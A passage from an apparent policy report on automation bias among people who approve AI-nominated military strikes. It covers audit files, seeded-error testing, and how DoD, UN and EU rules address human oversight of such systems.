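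| Could the approver refuse? | Earlier refusals in the unit and what followed them |
| Why did the answer change? | Both entries, and any new evidence that arrived between them |
| Do approvers here usually notice this kind of error? | The unit's results on similar seeded errors |

Such a file can protect an approver who wrote "cannot tell" before a superior ordered the strike. It can also show that an approver changed "goods truck" to "launcher" eight seconds after the machine's label appeared, with no new evidence.

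Test results also make commanders responsible. If approvers missed 40 percent of outdated labels in a March test and the commander kept the same time limit in April, that commander knowingly accepted the risk. Commanders therefore have a motive to avoid testing or withhold the results, so an office outside the chain of command should run the tests and hold copies of the strike files.

### What military rules require

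The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It addresses over-reliance mainly through training and through interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Because the directive covers weapon systems, software that only nominates targets may fall outside it.

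The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, calls on endorsing states to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, but is not legally binding.

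A United Nations group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), which records the draft as of 18 December 2025, states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", test the weapons in realistic simulations, and train their operators. The draft also rules out transferring responsibility to a machine. A force therefore could not blame the software, but it could still put all the blame on the person who gave approval.

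The December wording was provisional, and the experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026 after heavy cuts. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reports that a June draft still required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what these weapons do, but the final report does not. A delegate from the University of Nottingham had defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and actions, which an investigator would need to do after a bad strike. Russia, India and Israel had objected that such terms were unclear. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the final 15 hours. The December clause on automation bias may not have survived these changes, so it needs to be checked against the adopted report before being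 cited as the agreed UN position.

The report may not cover an approver's work, because it defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator stepping in. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could still extend to sensors and analytical software in a network, because it depends on what the components can do together. On that reading, targeting software might need a legal review even where a person normally approves each strike.

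Binding rules are not close. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a review conference of the treaty under which the experts work decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. It attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, as does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

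Even a binding duty to reduce automation bias would be hard to enforce without a measurable standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) raises a similar difficulty with the awareness requirement in the European Union's AI Act. A force could set a measurable standard in its own rules, for example by requiring each strike cell to miss fewer than 5 percent of seeded errors while working at its normal speed. Each cell would have to pass before going on duty and again after every major software update. The standard would also need a minimum rate for accepting correct recommendations, so that a cell could not pass by refusing every strike.
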